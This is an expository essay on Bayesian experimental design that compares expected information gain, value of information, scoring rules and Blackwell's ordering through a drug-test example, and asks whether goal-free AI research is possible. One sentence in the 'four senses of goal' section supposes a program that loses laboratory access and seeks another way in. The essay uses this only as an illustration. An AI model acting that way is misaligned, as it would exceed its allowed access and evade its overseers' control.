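# Whether information gain and value of information bring goals into the choice of experiments

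## Choosing experiments by their expected value

Bayesian experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing an experiment before any data are collected. An experiment is any procedure whose outcome depends, at least in probability, on something unknown: a clinical trial, a blood test, an hour of telescope time on a particular star. The statistician calculates the expected utility of each candidate experiment and recommends the one with the highest. The two main measures of expected utility are expected information gain, which is how much the experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about the unknown, and value of information, which is how much it is expected to improve the outcome of a later decision.

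Expected information gain seems not to depend on what anyone wants. It seems that a physicist and a drug regulator could disagree completely about which outcomes are worth having and still agree on which of two experiments is more informative. Whether the mathematics supports this is an open question, and the answer bears on whether a machine could choose experiments without having goals.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

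A prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the experiment, such as a probability of 0.5 that a drug works. Priors usually come from earlier experience. In *Bayesian Experimental Design* (1995), Chaloner and Verdinelli describe a University of Minnesota laboratory that ran 54 similar experiments on the potency of one drug, usually with six equally spaced doses and ten mice at each dose. The laboratory chose this layout because it was convenient. Chaloner and Verdinelli point out that the 54 results could supply a prior for later experiments. With that prior, one can ask whether a different set of doses would do better.

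Two tests of the drug are on offer. Test A is right 84% of the time either way: it comes out positive for 84% of drugs that work and negative for 84% of drugs that don't. Test B comes out positive in 60% of cases if the drug works and never if it does not. These percentages, the probabilities of an outcome under each hypothesis, make up the likelihood. Prior and likelihood together fix the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the outcome is known, by Bayes' theorem:

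p(works | positive) = p(works) · p(positive | works) / p(positive)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drugs, 500 work. Test A comes out positive for 420 of the drugs that work and 80 of those that don't, so a positive result raises the probability that a drug works to 420/500, or 0.84. A negative result lowers it to 0.16. Test B comes out positive for 300 drugs, all of which work, so a positive result proves that a drug works. But 70% of the time B comes out negative, which leaves the drug's status uncertain. Of the 700 drugs with negative results, 200 work, so the probability that any one of them works is 2/7, or about 0.29.

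### Averaging over outcomes that nobody has seen

An experimenter has to choose between Test A and Test B before seeing the result. After an experiment, a Bayesian bases inferences only on the data actually observed and ignores results that might have occurred but didn't, as Lindley (2000) explains in *The Philosophy of Statistics*. Before the experiment there are no data, so a Bayesian treats the outcome like any other unknown, assigning each possible result a probability and averaging over the results with those probabilities as weights. Chaloner and Verdinelli call design the only situation in which it makes sense for a Bayesian to average over possible data. The probabilities follow from the prior and the likelihood. In the example, Test A has a 0.5 chance of coming out positive and Test B has a 0.3 chance.

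The general formula adds a later act and a utility. Write e for the experiment, x for its outcome, a for the act that someone takes after seeing the outcome, and h for the hypothesis that is in fact true. Then

U(e) = Σₓ p(x | e) · maxₐ Σₕ p(h | x, e) · u(e, x, a, h)

The formula is best read from the right. The utility u is a number for how good it is to have run experiment e, seen x and done a, when h is true. For each possible outcome, we use the posterior to average u over the hypotheses for each act, and pick the act with the highest average. We then average these highest values over the outcomes, using the probability of each outcome, to get one number for the experiment. The best design is the experiment with the highest number. If the unknowns are continuous, integrals replace the sums. The procedure alternates between averaging over whatever is uncertain and maximizing over whatever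 is open to choice. Lindley remarks that this principle is simple, even where the calculations are formidable.

Since u depends on e, it can also include the money and effort an experiment takes, and an experimenter can subtract the price of the experiment. Tests A and B cost the same, so price doesn't affect the choice between them.

The formula does not specify u, so somebody has to supply it. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, a long survey of the field, describe the choice of a design criterion as a way to "encode the goal of performing an experiment", and they stress that different goals lead to different criteria. Specialists ordinarily talk this way, and the wording is not obviously imprecise, but "goal" may mean very little here.

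### Valuing an experiment by information

Expected information gain rests on a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for the study of communication. If a hypothesis has probability p, the entropy of the question whether it is true is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

in units of bits. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, which is the most that any yes-or-no question can have. Certainty has an entropy of 0. At a probability of 0.84 the entropy is 0.634 bits, and it is the same at 0.16, because being fairly sure that a drug fails is no more uncertain than being equally sure that it works.

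The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

EIG(e) = H(prior) − Σₓ p(x | e) · H(posterior after x)

For the drug, the initial entropy is 1 bit. Test A leaves 0.634 bits whichever way it comes out, so its EIG is 0.366 bits. Test B leaves 0 bits after a positive result, which has probability 0.3, and 0.863 bits after a negative result, which has probability 0.7. It leaves 0.604 bits on average, so its EIG is 0.396 bits. Test B is therefore slightly better by this measure.

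The average matters because a single outcome can leave the experimenter less certain than before. Suppose Test A has come out positive and the probability is now 0.84. If a second, independent run comes out negative, the two results cancel, the probability returns to 0.5, and the entropy rises from 0.634 bits to 1 bit. But no experiment raises entropy on average, so EIG is never negative. Huan and colleagues note that it is zero only when the outcome and the unknown are independent.

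EIG also equals the mutual information between the unknown and the outcome. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the outcome of Test A reduces uncertainty about whether the drug works by as much, on average, as learning whether the drug works would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Under either reading of EIG, someone must first specify the unknown, or target quantity. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) begins its definition with "some quantity that we will aim to gather information about", and adds that this can be almost anything, from a physical constant to a future prediction. In the example, the target quantity is whether the drug works, not why it works.

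The criterion goes back to the British statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 paper, *On a Measure of Information Provided by an Experiment*. He offered it for cases where the object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His reasoning at that point did not use the general formula, in which an act follows the experiment. Later writers derived EIG from that formula by treating a probability forecast as the act and grading it with a logarithmic score. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still starts from this derivation.

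Lindley's description fits a good deal of science. The astronomer Loredo observes in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* that econometrics and biometrics deal in decisions with obvious costs and benefits, whereas a study in the physical sciences usually ends in a report of what the data imply for various hypotheses. Nobody has to decide what to do about the orbit of a planet around another star, for example. If experiments can be measured without reference to goals anywhere, it should be in studies like these.

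### Valuing an experiment by the decision it improves

Regulators do have a decision to make, and around the time of Lindley's early work, a second tradition treated the later decision as the sole purpose of an experiment. Its standard early text is a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. Chaloner and Verdinelli credit that book with the approach in the general formula above, which Lindley adopted in 1972. In 1966 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, worked out how much a decision maker should pay to remove an uncertainty. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), which extends this line of research, places Howard's work in a lineage that starts with the mathematician David Blackwell and runs through Lindley.

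The idea is to compare two ideal decision makers who differ only in that one of them sees the outcome first. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information in just this way, as the best expected utility that anyone could reach with the signal minus the best that anyone could reach without it. When the signal is the outcome of an experiment, the usual name is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

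EVSI(e) = Σₓ p(x | e) · maxₐ Σₕ p(h | x, e) · u(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ p(h) · u(a, h)

EVSI cannot be negative either, since a decision maker can always ignore the outcome and do what they would have done anyway.

To calculate it for the drug, we need payoffs. Suppose approving a drug that works has a payoff of 100, approving one that fails has a payoff of −50, and not approving has a payoff of 0. Without a test, approval has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25, which is more than 0, so the regulator approves.

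With Test A, a positive result makes approval worth 0.84 × 100 − 0.16 × 50 = 76. A negative makes it worth 16 − 42 = −26, so the regulator refuses and gets 0. Each result has a probability of 0.5, the expected payoff is 38, and the EVSI is 38 − 25 = 13. With Test B, a positive makes approval worth the full 100. A negative makes it worth about −7, and again the regulator refuses. The expected payoff is 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the EVSI is 5. (Perfect knowledge of whether the drug works would be worth 25, so neither test comes close to that.)

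| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Probability that the drug works, after a positive | 0.84 | 1 |
| Probability that the drug works, after a negative | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| EIG, in bits | 0.366 | 0.396 |
| EVSI, in units of payoff | 13 | 5 |

The two criteria disagree, and EVSI favors Test A by a wide margin. Only a negative result can change the regulator's decision, because the regulator was going to approve the drug anyway. The certainty that Test B gives when it comes out positive is therefore worth nothing to this regulator. Among the 1,000 drugs, refusing every one that fails Test A keeps 420 duds off the market, which saves 21,000, but rejects 80 good drugs, which forgoes 8,000. The net gain is 13 per drug. Refusing every drug that fails Test B stops all 500 duds and saves 25,000, but rejects 200 good drugs and forgoes 20,000, for a net gain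 of 5 per drug. EIG doesn't take these gains and losses into account, because its formula doesn't include payoffs.

The problem can remain even when we measure information about what to do instead of information about the drug. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that an information-gain ranking can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of decision value, even when the target quantity is the best decision itself. The proof uses two independent unknowns, a fair coin and an unlikely event, and the decision maker must guess both. Suppose the event has a probability of 10%, a wrong guess about it loses 1, and a wrong guess about the coin loses 0.002. Revealing the coin yields 1 bit and revealing the event yields only 0.47, so ranking by information gain puts the coin first. But revealing the coin prevents an expected loss of only 0.001, against 0.1 for the event. The more informative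 choice is therefore worth a hundredth of the other, and this ratio can be made as small as one likes by reducing the loss from a wrong guess about the coin.

EIG does a poor job for a regulator with these payoffs, but that does not make it a mistake, because Lindley did not devise it for regulators. The disagreement does show that ranking experiments by how informative they are is different from ranking them by how useful they are, so anyone who designs by EIG, for whatever reason, has chosen the first ranking.

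Lindley's view changed over the years. By 2000 he held that an inference has value only if someone can use it to act, and he cited Marx's remark that the point is to change the world and not just to understand it. In the same paper he still allowed for experiments that only gather information, but he fitted them into the decision framework, so an experimenter with no decision in mind is a special case of the decision maker.

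### Four senses of "goal"

People often have different things in mind when they argue about whether choosing experiments by information gain brings in a goal. At least four of these need to be separated.

- A criterion that ranks options. "Run the test with the highest EIG" is a goal in this sense, and so is "take the shortest route" in a navigation program.
- A value judgement in the inputs. Someone decided that approving a useless drug loses 50 and not 500.
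- A preference over states of the world. The regulator would rather that patients recovered, and would rather it whether or not anyone ran a test.
- A persistent pursuit by the system itself. A program that lost its access to the laboratory and looked for another way in, so as to go on experimenting, would have a goal of this kind.

Every method for choosing experiments has a goal in the first sense, because it must rank them somehow, so a claim that information gain is free of goals has to concern the other three. In EVSI, the value judgements are explicit. They are the 100 and the −50, and Lindley insists that such numbers belong to the decision maker, not to the statistician who writes them down. EIG has no such explicit numbers, but it might contain value judgements in a less visible form, for instance in the choice of which unknowns to measure uncertainty about.

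Whether a chooser has preferences or pursues anything depends on the chooser, not on the formula it uses. A spreadsheet can compute both rows of figures for Tests A and B, and it clearly has no preferences or pursuits. This is less clear for a system that runs the cycle Loredo describes, in which the system updates the probabilities after each round of observation and uses them to choose the next observation, for as long as the project lasts.

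If information gain were free of goals in the last three senses, a system could direct research without having any goals. It could decide which compounds to test and which measurements to repeat, and leave all judgements about what the knowledge is for to people. Nobody would need to check whether its goals matched ours. Hopes of this kind lie behind Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI that explains and predicts without goals of its own. But if the criterion or its inputs bring in goals, whoever supplies them is steering the research, including the system if it supplies its own.

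## Information gain as a utility function

The general formula for choosing experiments has no obvious place for the scientists Lindley had in mind, who have no decision to make. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, found a way to fit them in. He granted that scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results. But a scientist does do one thing after an experiment, which is to report what to believe. If we treat the report as the act and grade it in a suitable way, the value of an experiment turns out to be exactly its EIG. (The statistician I. J. Good had discussed the idea ten years earlier, according to *Changes in Utility as Information*.)

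### Reporting a belief as the act

Suppose the scientist in the drug example must publish a probability r that the drug works, and is graded once the truth is known. A scoring rule is a formula for such grades. Some of the earliest uses were in weather forecasting (Dawid and Musio, *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, 2014). The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability the scientist gave to the true outcome. It is log₂ r if the drug works and log₂(1 − r) if it doesn't. Complete confidence in the truth scores 0, and every other report scores less. A report of 0.5 scores −1 either way. A report of 0.84 scores −0.25 if the drug works and −2.64 if it doesn't.

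Under the log score, a scientist maximizes their expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. After a positive result from Test A, the scientist believes that the drug works with probability 0.84, and reporting 0.84 has an expected score of −0.634. Exaggerating to 0.95 lowers the expected score to −0.754. In general, reporting r when you believe p lowers your expected score by Σₕ p(h) · log₂[p(h)/r(h)], which is positive unless r equals p, when it is zero.

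A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true beliefs always gives the best expected score. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the probability reported for the true answer, a scientist who believed 0.84 would expect a score of 0.73 from reporting that belief and 0.84 from claiming certainty. A proper score is a utility function, and *Heckerthoughts* (2023) introduces it as one used to get honest probabilities from experts.

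Bernardo's result follows when the log score takes the place of u in the formula for EVSI. After an outcome x, the best report is the posterior, because the score is proper. Its expected score is Σₕ p(h | x, e) · log₂ p(h | x, e), which is the entropy of the posterior with a minus sign in front. Without the experiment, the best report is the prior, and its expected score is minus the entropy of the prior. Averaging over outcomes and subtracting gives

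EVSI(e) = Σₓ p(x | e) · [−H(posterior after x)] − [−H(prior)] = EIG(e)

For the drug, the expected score is −1 with no test, −0.634 with Test A and −0.604 with Test B. The improvements are 0.366 and 0.396, the same numbers as before.

Two changes to the log score don't affect how it ranks experiments, and a later essay with the same title as Bernardo's paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, covers both. Multiplying the score by a positive constant only changes the unit. Adding a bonus that depends on the truth but not on the report doesn't affect the ranking either, because the expected bonus is the same before an experiment as it is on average afterwards. Suppose the scientist receives an extra 1,000 if the drug works. The expected bonus is 500 with no test, and it averages 500 after Test A or Test B. So a scientist who badly wants the drug to work ranks the tests the same way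 as one who doesn't care whether it works.

This neutrality is real, and it may be much of what people mean when they call information gain free of goals. But it isn't special to the log score, because the same bonus would cancel out of the regulator's EVSI, which nobody calls free of goals.

The derivation also assumes that the scientist's model of the experiment is correct. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* drops this assumption by letting an imaginary opponent distort the model within limits. The log score then leads to a different measure of information, with a parameter for how much the experimenter trusts the model.

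### Why the logarithm

There are infinitely many proper scores, and Bernardo chose this one because it is local. A score is local if it depends only on the probability reported for the true possibility, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the false ones. When there are more than two possibilities, the log score is the only smooth, proper score that is local, apart from the two harmless changes above.

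To sketch the proof, suppose three hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and let f be the score as a function of the probability given to the true hypothesis. If reporting the probabilities honestly maximizes the expected score, then shifting a little probability from one hypothesis to another cannot raise it. That requires p₁ · f′(p₁) = p₂ · f′(p₂), where f′ is the slope of f. Since this must hold for any two probabilities that add up to less than 1, x · f′(x) must be the same for every x, and only a logarithm has that property. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* credits the theorem to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and proves it without assuming that f is smooth.

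The argument fails when there are only two hypotheses, such as that a drug works or that it doesn't. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the condition links x only to 1 − x, and many functions satisfy it. The probability given to the truth also determines the rest of the report, so every score is local and requiring locality rules none of them out. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) therefore restricts the theorem to more than two outcomes.

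Is locality neutral in the cases where it has force? McCutcheon defends it with an example in which a coin that may be biased is tossed, and a die is rolled only if the coin lands tails. Amy gives heads a probability of 0.7, tails and a six 0.1, and tails and another number 0.2. Beatrice also gives heads 0.7, but gives the other two outcomes 0.15 each. The coin lands heads. The log score treats them equally, because both gave heads 0.7. A quadratic score, which adds up the squared gaps between the report and the truth, gives Amy a penalty of 0.140 and Beatrice 0.135. Amy can fairly complain that her penalty is larger only because of a disagreement about a die that nobody rolled, and locality prevents this.

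The story is persuasive because the two falsehoods, a six and another number, are equally far from the truth. In much of science, some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. Suppose the best dose of a drug is 50 milligrams, and two pharmacologists each gave that dose a probability of 0.2. One put the remaining 0.8 on 40 and 60 milligrams, the other on 500. The log score grades them equally, though most people who had to prescribe the drug would not. Choosing a local score therefore means deciding that near misses earn no credit, which is a judgement about which errors matter. Even the admiring essay on Bernardo's result concedes that locality is harder to motivate than honesty.

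The log score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns the truth a probability of zero. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that this makes such a report "an unforgivable sin", and that a score should not depend so heavily on the difference between one in a hundred thousand and one in ten billion, since there is rarely a good reason to prefer one figure to the other. McCutcheon answers that the penalties are mild in practice, because the penalty for giving the truth a chance of one in a trillion is only about 40 bits. McCutcheon thinks the infinite penalty for a probability of exactly zero is fair, since a person with that belief would lose bet after bet on it. This may be right, but it judges a belief by what happens to someone who acts on it, which is an odd defense for a criterion meant for people with no decisions to make.

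### Other scores choose other experiments

In the drug example, the obvious alternative is the quadratic score, usually named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which gives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the drug works and r² if it doesn't. It is also proper. Dawid and Musio give the expected penalty as p(1 − p) for someone who believes the probability is p and reports it. This is also the variance of the unknown if we write 1 for a drug that works and 0 for one that doesn't.

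The variance is 0.25 before any test. Test A leaves a variance of 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134 whether the result is positive or negative. Test B leaves 0 after a positive result and 2/7 × 5/7 = 0.204 after a negative one, for an average of 0.143. Lower variance is better, so the quadratic score favors Test A, whereas the log score favored Test B.

A cruder grade gives the scientist one point if the hypothesis they name as likelier after the test is correct, and zero otherwise. Test A also scores higher on this grade, because the scientist names the right hypothesis 84% of the time after Test A and 80% of the time after Test B.

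| How the report is graded | Gain from Test A | Gain from Test B | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (the gain is EIG, in bits) | 0.366 | 0.396 | B |
| Quadratic score (the gain is the drop in variance) | 0.116 | 0.107 | A |
| One point for a correct guess | 0.34 | 0.30 | A |
| The regulator's payoffs (the gain is EVSI) | 13 | 5 | A |

The regulator belongs in this table because decision problems can be turned into proper scores. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that for any decision problem there is a proper score that gives every possible signal the same value as the decision problem does. The score is the utility that results from choosing the act that would be best if the reported belief were true. With the regulator's payoffs, approval is worthwhile when the probability that the drug works exceeds 1/3, so any report above 1/3 counts as approval and scores 100 if the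 drug works and −50 if it fails. Misreporting a belief never raises the expected score, but it doesn't always lower it, since reports of 0.4 and 0.9 score the same. EIG and EVSI are the same kind of quantity, because EIG is the EVSI of a decision problem in which the decision is what to report and the payoff is the log score.

We can work out what sort of decision maker the log score favors by considering regulators with different approval thresholds. A regulator with threshold t approves the drug if the probability that it works exceeds t. The regulator's loss is t for approving a dud and 1 − t for rejecting a good drug, so a regulator with a high threshold mostly fears duds. Regulators with thresholds below 0.16 would approve the drug after any result, so neither test is worth anything to them. Test A is worth more to regulators with thresholds between 0.16 and 0.6. Test B is worth more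 to those with thresholds above 0.6, because they want strong evidence before they approve, and a positive result from Test B proves that the drug works.

A test's total value to all of these regulators depends on how the thresholds are weighted. If every threshold has the same weight, the total is proportional to the drop in variance, and Test A scores higher. If threshold t has the weight 1/[t(1 − t)], the total is the EIG, apart from a change of unit, and Test B scores higher. Under these weights, a regulator with a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 0.5. For a yes-or-no question, then, ranking experiments by EIG is the same as ranking them by their total value to a population of decision makers in which those who demand near-certainty, in either direction, have most of the influence. Blackwell's theorem identifies pairs of experiments that every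 population would rank the same way, whatever its weights, but Tests A and B are not such a pair.

The best practical argument for the log score is that scientists work for users they will never meet. In *Bayesian Reference Analysis* (1998), Bernardo says that scientists have to communicate the full probability distribution if people are to calculate expected utilities in any future decision problem. In *Cryptic Issues on Statistical Inference*, he pairs the logarithmic loss with reporting a whole distribution and the quadratic loss with reporting a single estimate. This is a good reason to publish distributions but a weaker reason to choose experiments by the log score, because the quadratic score also elicits a full and honest probability for the drug. The two scores weight future users differently, and not knowing who those users will be doesn't determine which weights are right.

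### Fisher information gain

Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie (2019), in *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations*, apply Bernardo's argument to another score, the Hyvärinen score. It applies to continuous unknowns, such as the rate at which a body clears a drug, and depends on the slope and curvature of the logarithm of the reported density at the true value, not on the density's height there. The score is proper, and it is also local under the relaxed definition in *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011), which requires only that a score depend on the forecast solely in the immediate neighborhood of what actually happens. The log score meets this definition too. So even for continuous unknowns, the log score is unique only under the strictest definition of locality.

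With the Hyvärinen score, the value of an experiment is its expected Fisher information gain. Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in a parameter. When there are several parameters, the criterion adds up the Fisher information for each. It is fast to compute because it often needs no posterior calculations. In a pharmacokinetic example, Prangle and colleagues chose when to take 15 measurements of a patient's drug concentration over a day. Each run took 1.4 seconds, compared with at least 36 seconds for the faster of the two EIG methods they compared it with.

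The resulting design was poor because it put all 15 measurements at about hour 12. The model has three unknown parameters, and repeated measurements at a single time cannot identify all three. The posterior was very precise about one combination of two parameters but gave almost no information about either one separately.

Maximizing expected Fisher information can lead an experimenter to ignore one parameter entirely. For example, an experimenter might have one unit of time to divide between counting two kinds of event, whose rates are unknown, with equipment that is twice as sensitive to the first kind. If a fraction τ of the time goes to the first kind, the expected Fisher information under the priors that Prangle and colleagues use is 2τ + (1 − τ), or 1 + τ. This is highest at τ = 1, so the experimenter spends all the time on the first kind and learns nothing about the second. Maximizing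 expected information gain (EIG) would instead divide the time between them. The total for Fisher information doesn't account for diminishing returns, so extra precision about one parameter can make up for complete ignorance about another.

The criterion also depends on units. Expressing a rate per minute instead of per hour multiplies its Fisher information by 3,600, and this can change which experiment scores best. EIG is the same in any units, which is a solid point in its favor.

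Overstall (2020), in *Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments*, shows that these cases are not unusual. For a broad class of standard statistical models, an experimenter can always maximize Fisher information gain by running every trial at the same setting. In a common type of regression, the best designs under this criterion use only the extreme settings, so they cannot reveal whether the response curves in between. Overstall warns against using the criterion as a default, but sees nothing to fix if the experimenter's goal is Fisher information gain and the later analysis is Bayesian. Prangle and colleagues repair the criterion by adding an adversary, who sees the design and then picks the parameterization in which the design does worst. This replaces the sum with a determinant and leads to a criterion related to classical D-optimality.

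Both papers show that deriving a criterion from a proper score does not guarantee sensible experiments. The Hyvärinen score elicits honest reports, as the log score does, but the designs it produces look bad because we expect to learn something about every parameter from an experiment. That expectation comes from our purposes, not from the definition of a proper score.

### From a utility to a goal

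Bernardo's theorem invites an argument that information gain was never free of goals. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Choosing the experiment with the highest EIG is the same as maximizing the expected value of a utility function, the log score.
2. Anyone who maximizes the expected value of a utility function prefers what the function ranks higher.
3. To have such preferences is to have a goal.
4. So anyone who chooses experiments by EIG has a goal.

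The theorem establishes the opening premise, at least where the model of the experiment is correct, but the step from a utility function to a preference is weak. A utility function is a set of numbers that reproduces a ranking, and any ranking has one. For example, a laboratory might always run its tests in alphabetical order. The utility in the general formula may depend on the experiment, so we can assign 26 to Test A, 25 to Test B, and so on. The laboratory then maximizes expected utility, but this gives us no reason to think its staff value tests for their place in the alphabet.

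Rewriting is just as easy with scoring rules. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) proves that every proper score arises from some decision problem. The proof, which the paper calls "somewhat trivial", takes the report as the decision and the score as the loss. Conversely, according to *Changes in Utility as Information*, expected information can be defined directly from a convex function on probability distributions, without specifying any decision problem. A scientist could therefore start from Shannon's entropy, without Bernardo's account of reports and grades, and choose exactly the same experiments.

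This reply succeeds against the argument as stated. We can't infer people's motives from the fact that the criterion they use can be written as an expected utility. Bernardo set out only to show that one procedure is a special case of another.

A better argument doesn't rely on motives. The alphabetical utility is empty because it depends only on the names of the tests, whereas the log score depends on the report and the truth, and fixes how serious each error is relative to the others. Under the log score, the penalty for being 99% sure of something false is 6.64 bits, exactly twice the penalty for being 90% sure of it. Under the quadratic score, it is only about a fifth larger. These ratios are substantive, and they determine whether the laboratory buys Test A or Test B. Starting from entropy doesn't avoid the choice of score, because p(1 − p) also measures uncertainty. Someone who uses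 Shannon's formula instead has adopted the log score's ratios, even if no one ever files a report.

For yes-or-no questions, locality excludes no score, so the uniqueness theorem does not make EIG's logarithm the only correct measure of information. For larger sets of hypotheses it does so only if near misses deserve no credit, which is sometimes reasonable and sometimes not. Invariance to units is another reason to prefer EIG to Fisher information gain, but it does not rule out the quadratic score for the drug, where the unknown has no units. It seems more sensible to let the choice of loss depend on why someone is running the experiment, as Oates, Cockayne and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimality Criteria for Probabilistic Numerical Methods*. They point out that two posteriors can lead to the same best estimate of a quantity but express very different amounts of uncertainty about it,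 so people who want an estimate and people who want to know how far to trust it may need different experiments.

Like every criterion, EIG involves a goal in the first of the four senses. It also involves one in the second sense, a value judgement in the inputs, though this judgement is much more limited than the one behind the regulator's 100 and −50. It covers how bad it is to be wrong to various degrees, but not whether anyone would be glad if the drug worked. It is easy to overlook because the weights are built into the formula.

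## Rankings of experiments that hold for every goal

EIG ranks Test B above Test A because of how it weights different errors, and other weights reverse the order. One way to avoid choosing weights is to rank two experiments only when their order is the same under every choice of weights. The mathematician David Blackwell worked out when this happens.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took his definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Experiment X is more informative than experiment Y if, in every decision problem, a decision maker who has X can achieve any expected losses achievable with Y. This covers all payoffs and priors, so people who agree on the likelihoods should accept the ranking even if their goals and prior beliefs differ.

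### Garbling

For example, suppose we run Test B twice, independently, and count the pair as positive if either run is positive. A drug that works comes out negative both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the double test is positive for 84% of drugs that work and for none that don't. Now suppose a clerk who knows nothing about the drugs records about 3% of the positives as negative and 16% of the negatives as positive. The records are then positive for 84% of drugs that work and 16% of those that don't, the same rates as Test A. Statisticians call this kind of noise a garbling, which means it alters the result at random, in a way that doesn't depend on the truth.

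Test A is a garbling of the double Test B, so nobody has a reason to prefer Test A at the same price. Anyone with the double test could add the clerk's noise by rolling dice and then act as they would have on Test A. They would approve the same share of good drugs and the same share of duds, and so get the same expected payoff, whatever their payoffs and prior. They can often do better by leaving the noise out.

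Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, which is harder to prove. If X is at least as good as Y for every decision maker, then Y is a garbling of X. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two hypotheses. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

For a yes-or-no question, we can show why the converse holds by plotting each approval policy as a point, given by the share of good drugs it approves and the share of duds it approves. The policies available with Test A fill a parallelogram whose corners are approving nothing, everything, only the positives and only the negatives. The points in between are policies that randomize. The same parallelogram contains every two-outcome test that garbling can produce from Test A. If a two-outcome test is not a garbling of Test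 A, its point lies outside, and a straight line separates it from the parallelogram. Each such line corresponds to a set of payoffs, because the expected payoff is a fixed amount for each good drug approved plus a fixed amount, usually negative, for each dud approved. A regulator with those payoffs does better with the other test than with any policy based on Test A.

### Why nobody can rank Tests A and B for everyone

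Test B comes back positive for 60% of good drugs and no duds. To approve 60% of good drugs using Test A, a regulator would also have to approve at least 11% of duds, so Test B is not a garbling of Test A. Test A comes back positive for 84% of good drugs and 16% of duds. To approve 84% of good drugs using a single run of Test B, a regulator would have to approve every drug that tests positive and 60% of those that test negative, and so would approve 60% of duds. Test A is therefore not a garbling of Test B either, and by Blackwell's theorem some decision makers must disagree about which test is better.

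The regulator who loses 50 by approving a dud prefers Test A, by 13 to 5. Suppose a second regulator has the same prior and payoffs, except that approving a dud loses 200. Without a test, approval is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so this regulator refuses and gets 0. A positive result from Test A makes approval worth 84 − 32 = 52 and occurs half the time, so Test A is worth 26. A positive result from Test B makes approval worth 100 and occurs 30% of the time, so Test B is worth 30 and the second regulator prefers it.

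| Loss from approving a dud | Value of Test A | Value of Test B | Value of Test B run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 5 | 17 |
| 150 | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| 200 | 26 | 30 | 42 |
| 600 | 0 | 30 | 42 |

The posteriors explain the disagreement. Test A moves the probability that the drug works to 0.84 or 0.16, and Test B moves it to 1 or 0.286. By Blackwell's rule for two-outcome tests of a yes-or-no question, test X beats test Y if and only if X's higher posterior is at least as high as Y's and its lower posterior is at least as low. Neither test beats the other here, because Test B has the higher upper posterior but Test A has the lower lower one. The first regulator would approve the drug anyway and needs a good reason to refuse, which Test A is better at providing. The second needs a good reason to approve, so Test B is more useful to them.

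Blackwell's order is therefore partial, and it can be very strict. Even a hundred runs of Test A do not beat one run of Test B, because a regulator with a large enough loss from duds would approve only at a probability of exactly 1, which no number of runs of Test A can reach. With three hypotheses, small changes can make experiments incomparable. Blackwell considers a test that comes out positive with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which hypothesis is true. It beats a much weaker test with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but not one with probabilities of 0.4, 0.51 and 0.6, because any garbling of the first test keeps the middle probability exactly halfway between the other two.

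The order settles some practical design questions. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a gene variant and a disease are unrelated or overlap to some specified degree, and already knows how common each one is. The researcher can sample people with the variant, people without it, people with the disease or people without it. Blackwell proved that sampling only from the rarest of these four groups is best whatever decision will follow, so choosing the group requires knowing the researcher's question but not how the answer will be used.

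Considering only the accuracy of beliefs, and ignoring practical decisions, does not produce a fuller ranking. Pruss (2025) explains that requiring one experiment to be at least as good as another under every proper scoring rule gives the same ranking as Blackwell's comparison. A scientist who cares only about accuracy, but has no view about which errors are worse, therefore cannot rank Tests A and B either.

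### Whether free information always helps

EVSI is never negative because, in Blackwell's terms, ignoring a result is an extreme form of garbling. In a well-known 1967 version of this point, I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might lead to a different choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

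Good's theorem seems to imply that gathering free information is worthwhile whatever the goal. But it assumes that the observer maximizes expected utility, updates by Bayes' theorem and controls the later act, and that looking doesn't change the facts on which the act depends. Wheeler notes that Bayesians usually explain apparent exceptions by saying that the information wasn't really free. This reply works for fees, delays and effort, but it is less convincing when other people respond to the information or when the observer doesn't maximize expected utility.

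Suppose a patients' group has the first regulator's payoffs, 100 and −50, but the decision belongs to an agency that approves a drug only if the probability that it works is at least 0.5. With no test, the agency approves, and the group's expected payoff is 25. Now suppose a free test is available that is right 55% of the time. After a negative result, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and the agency refuses, although approval would still be worth 17.5 to the group. The group's expected payoff with the test is 16.25, so it would prefer that nobody run the test.

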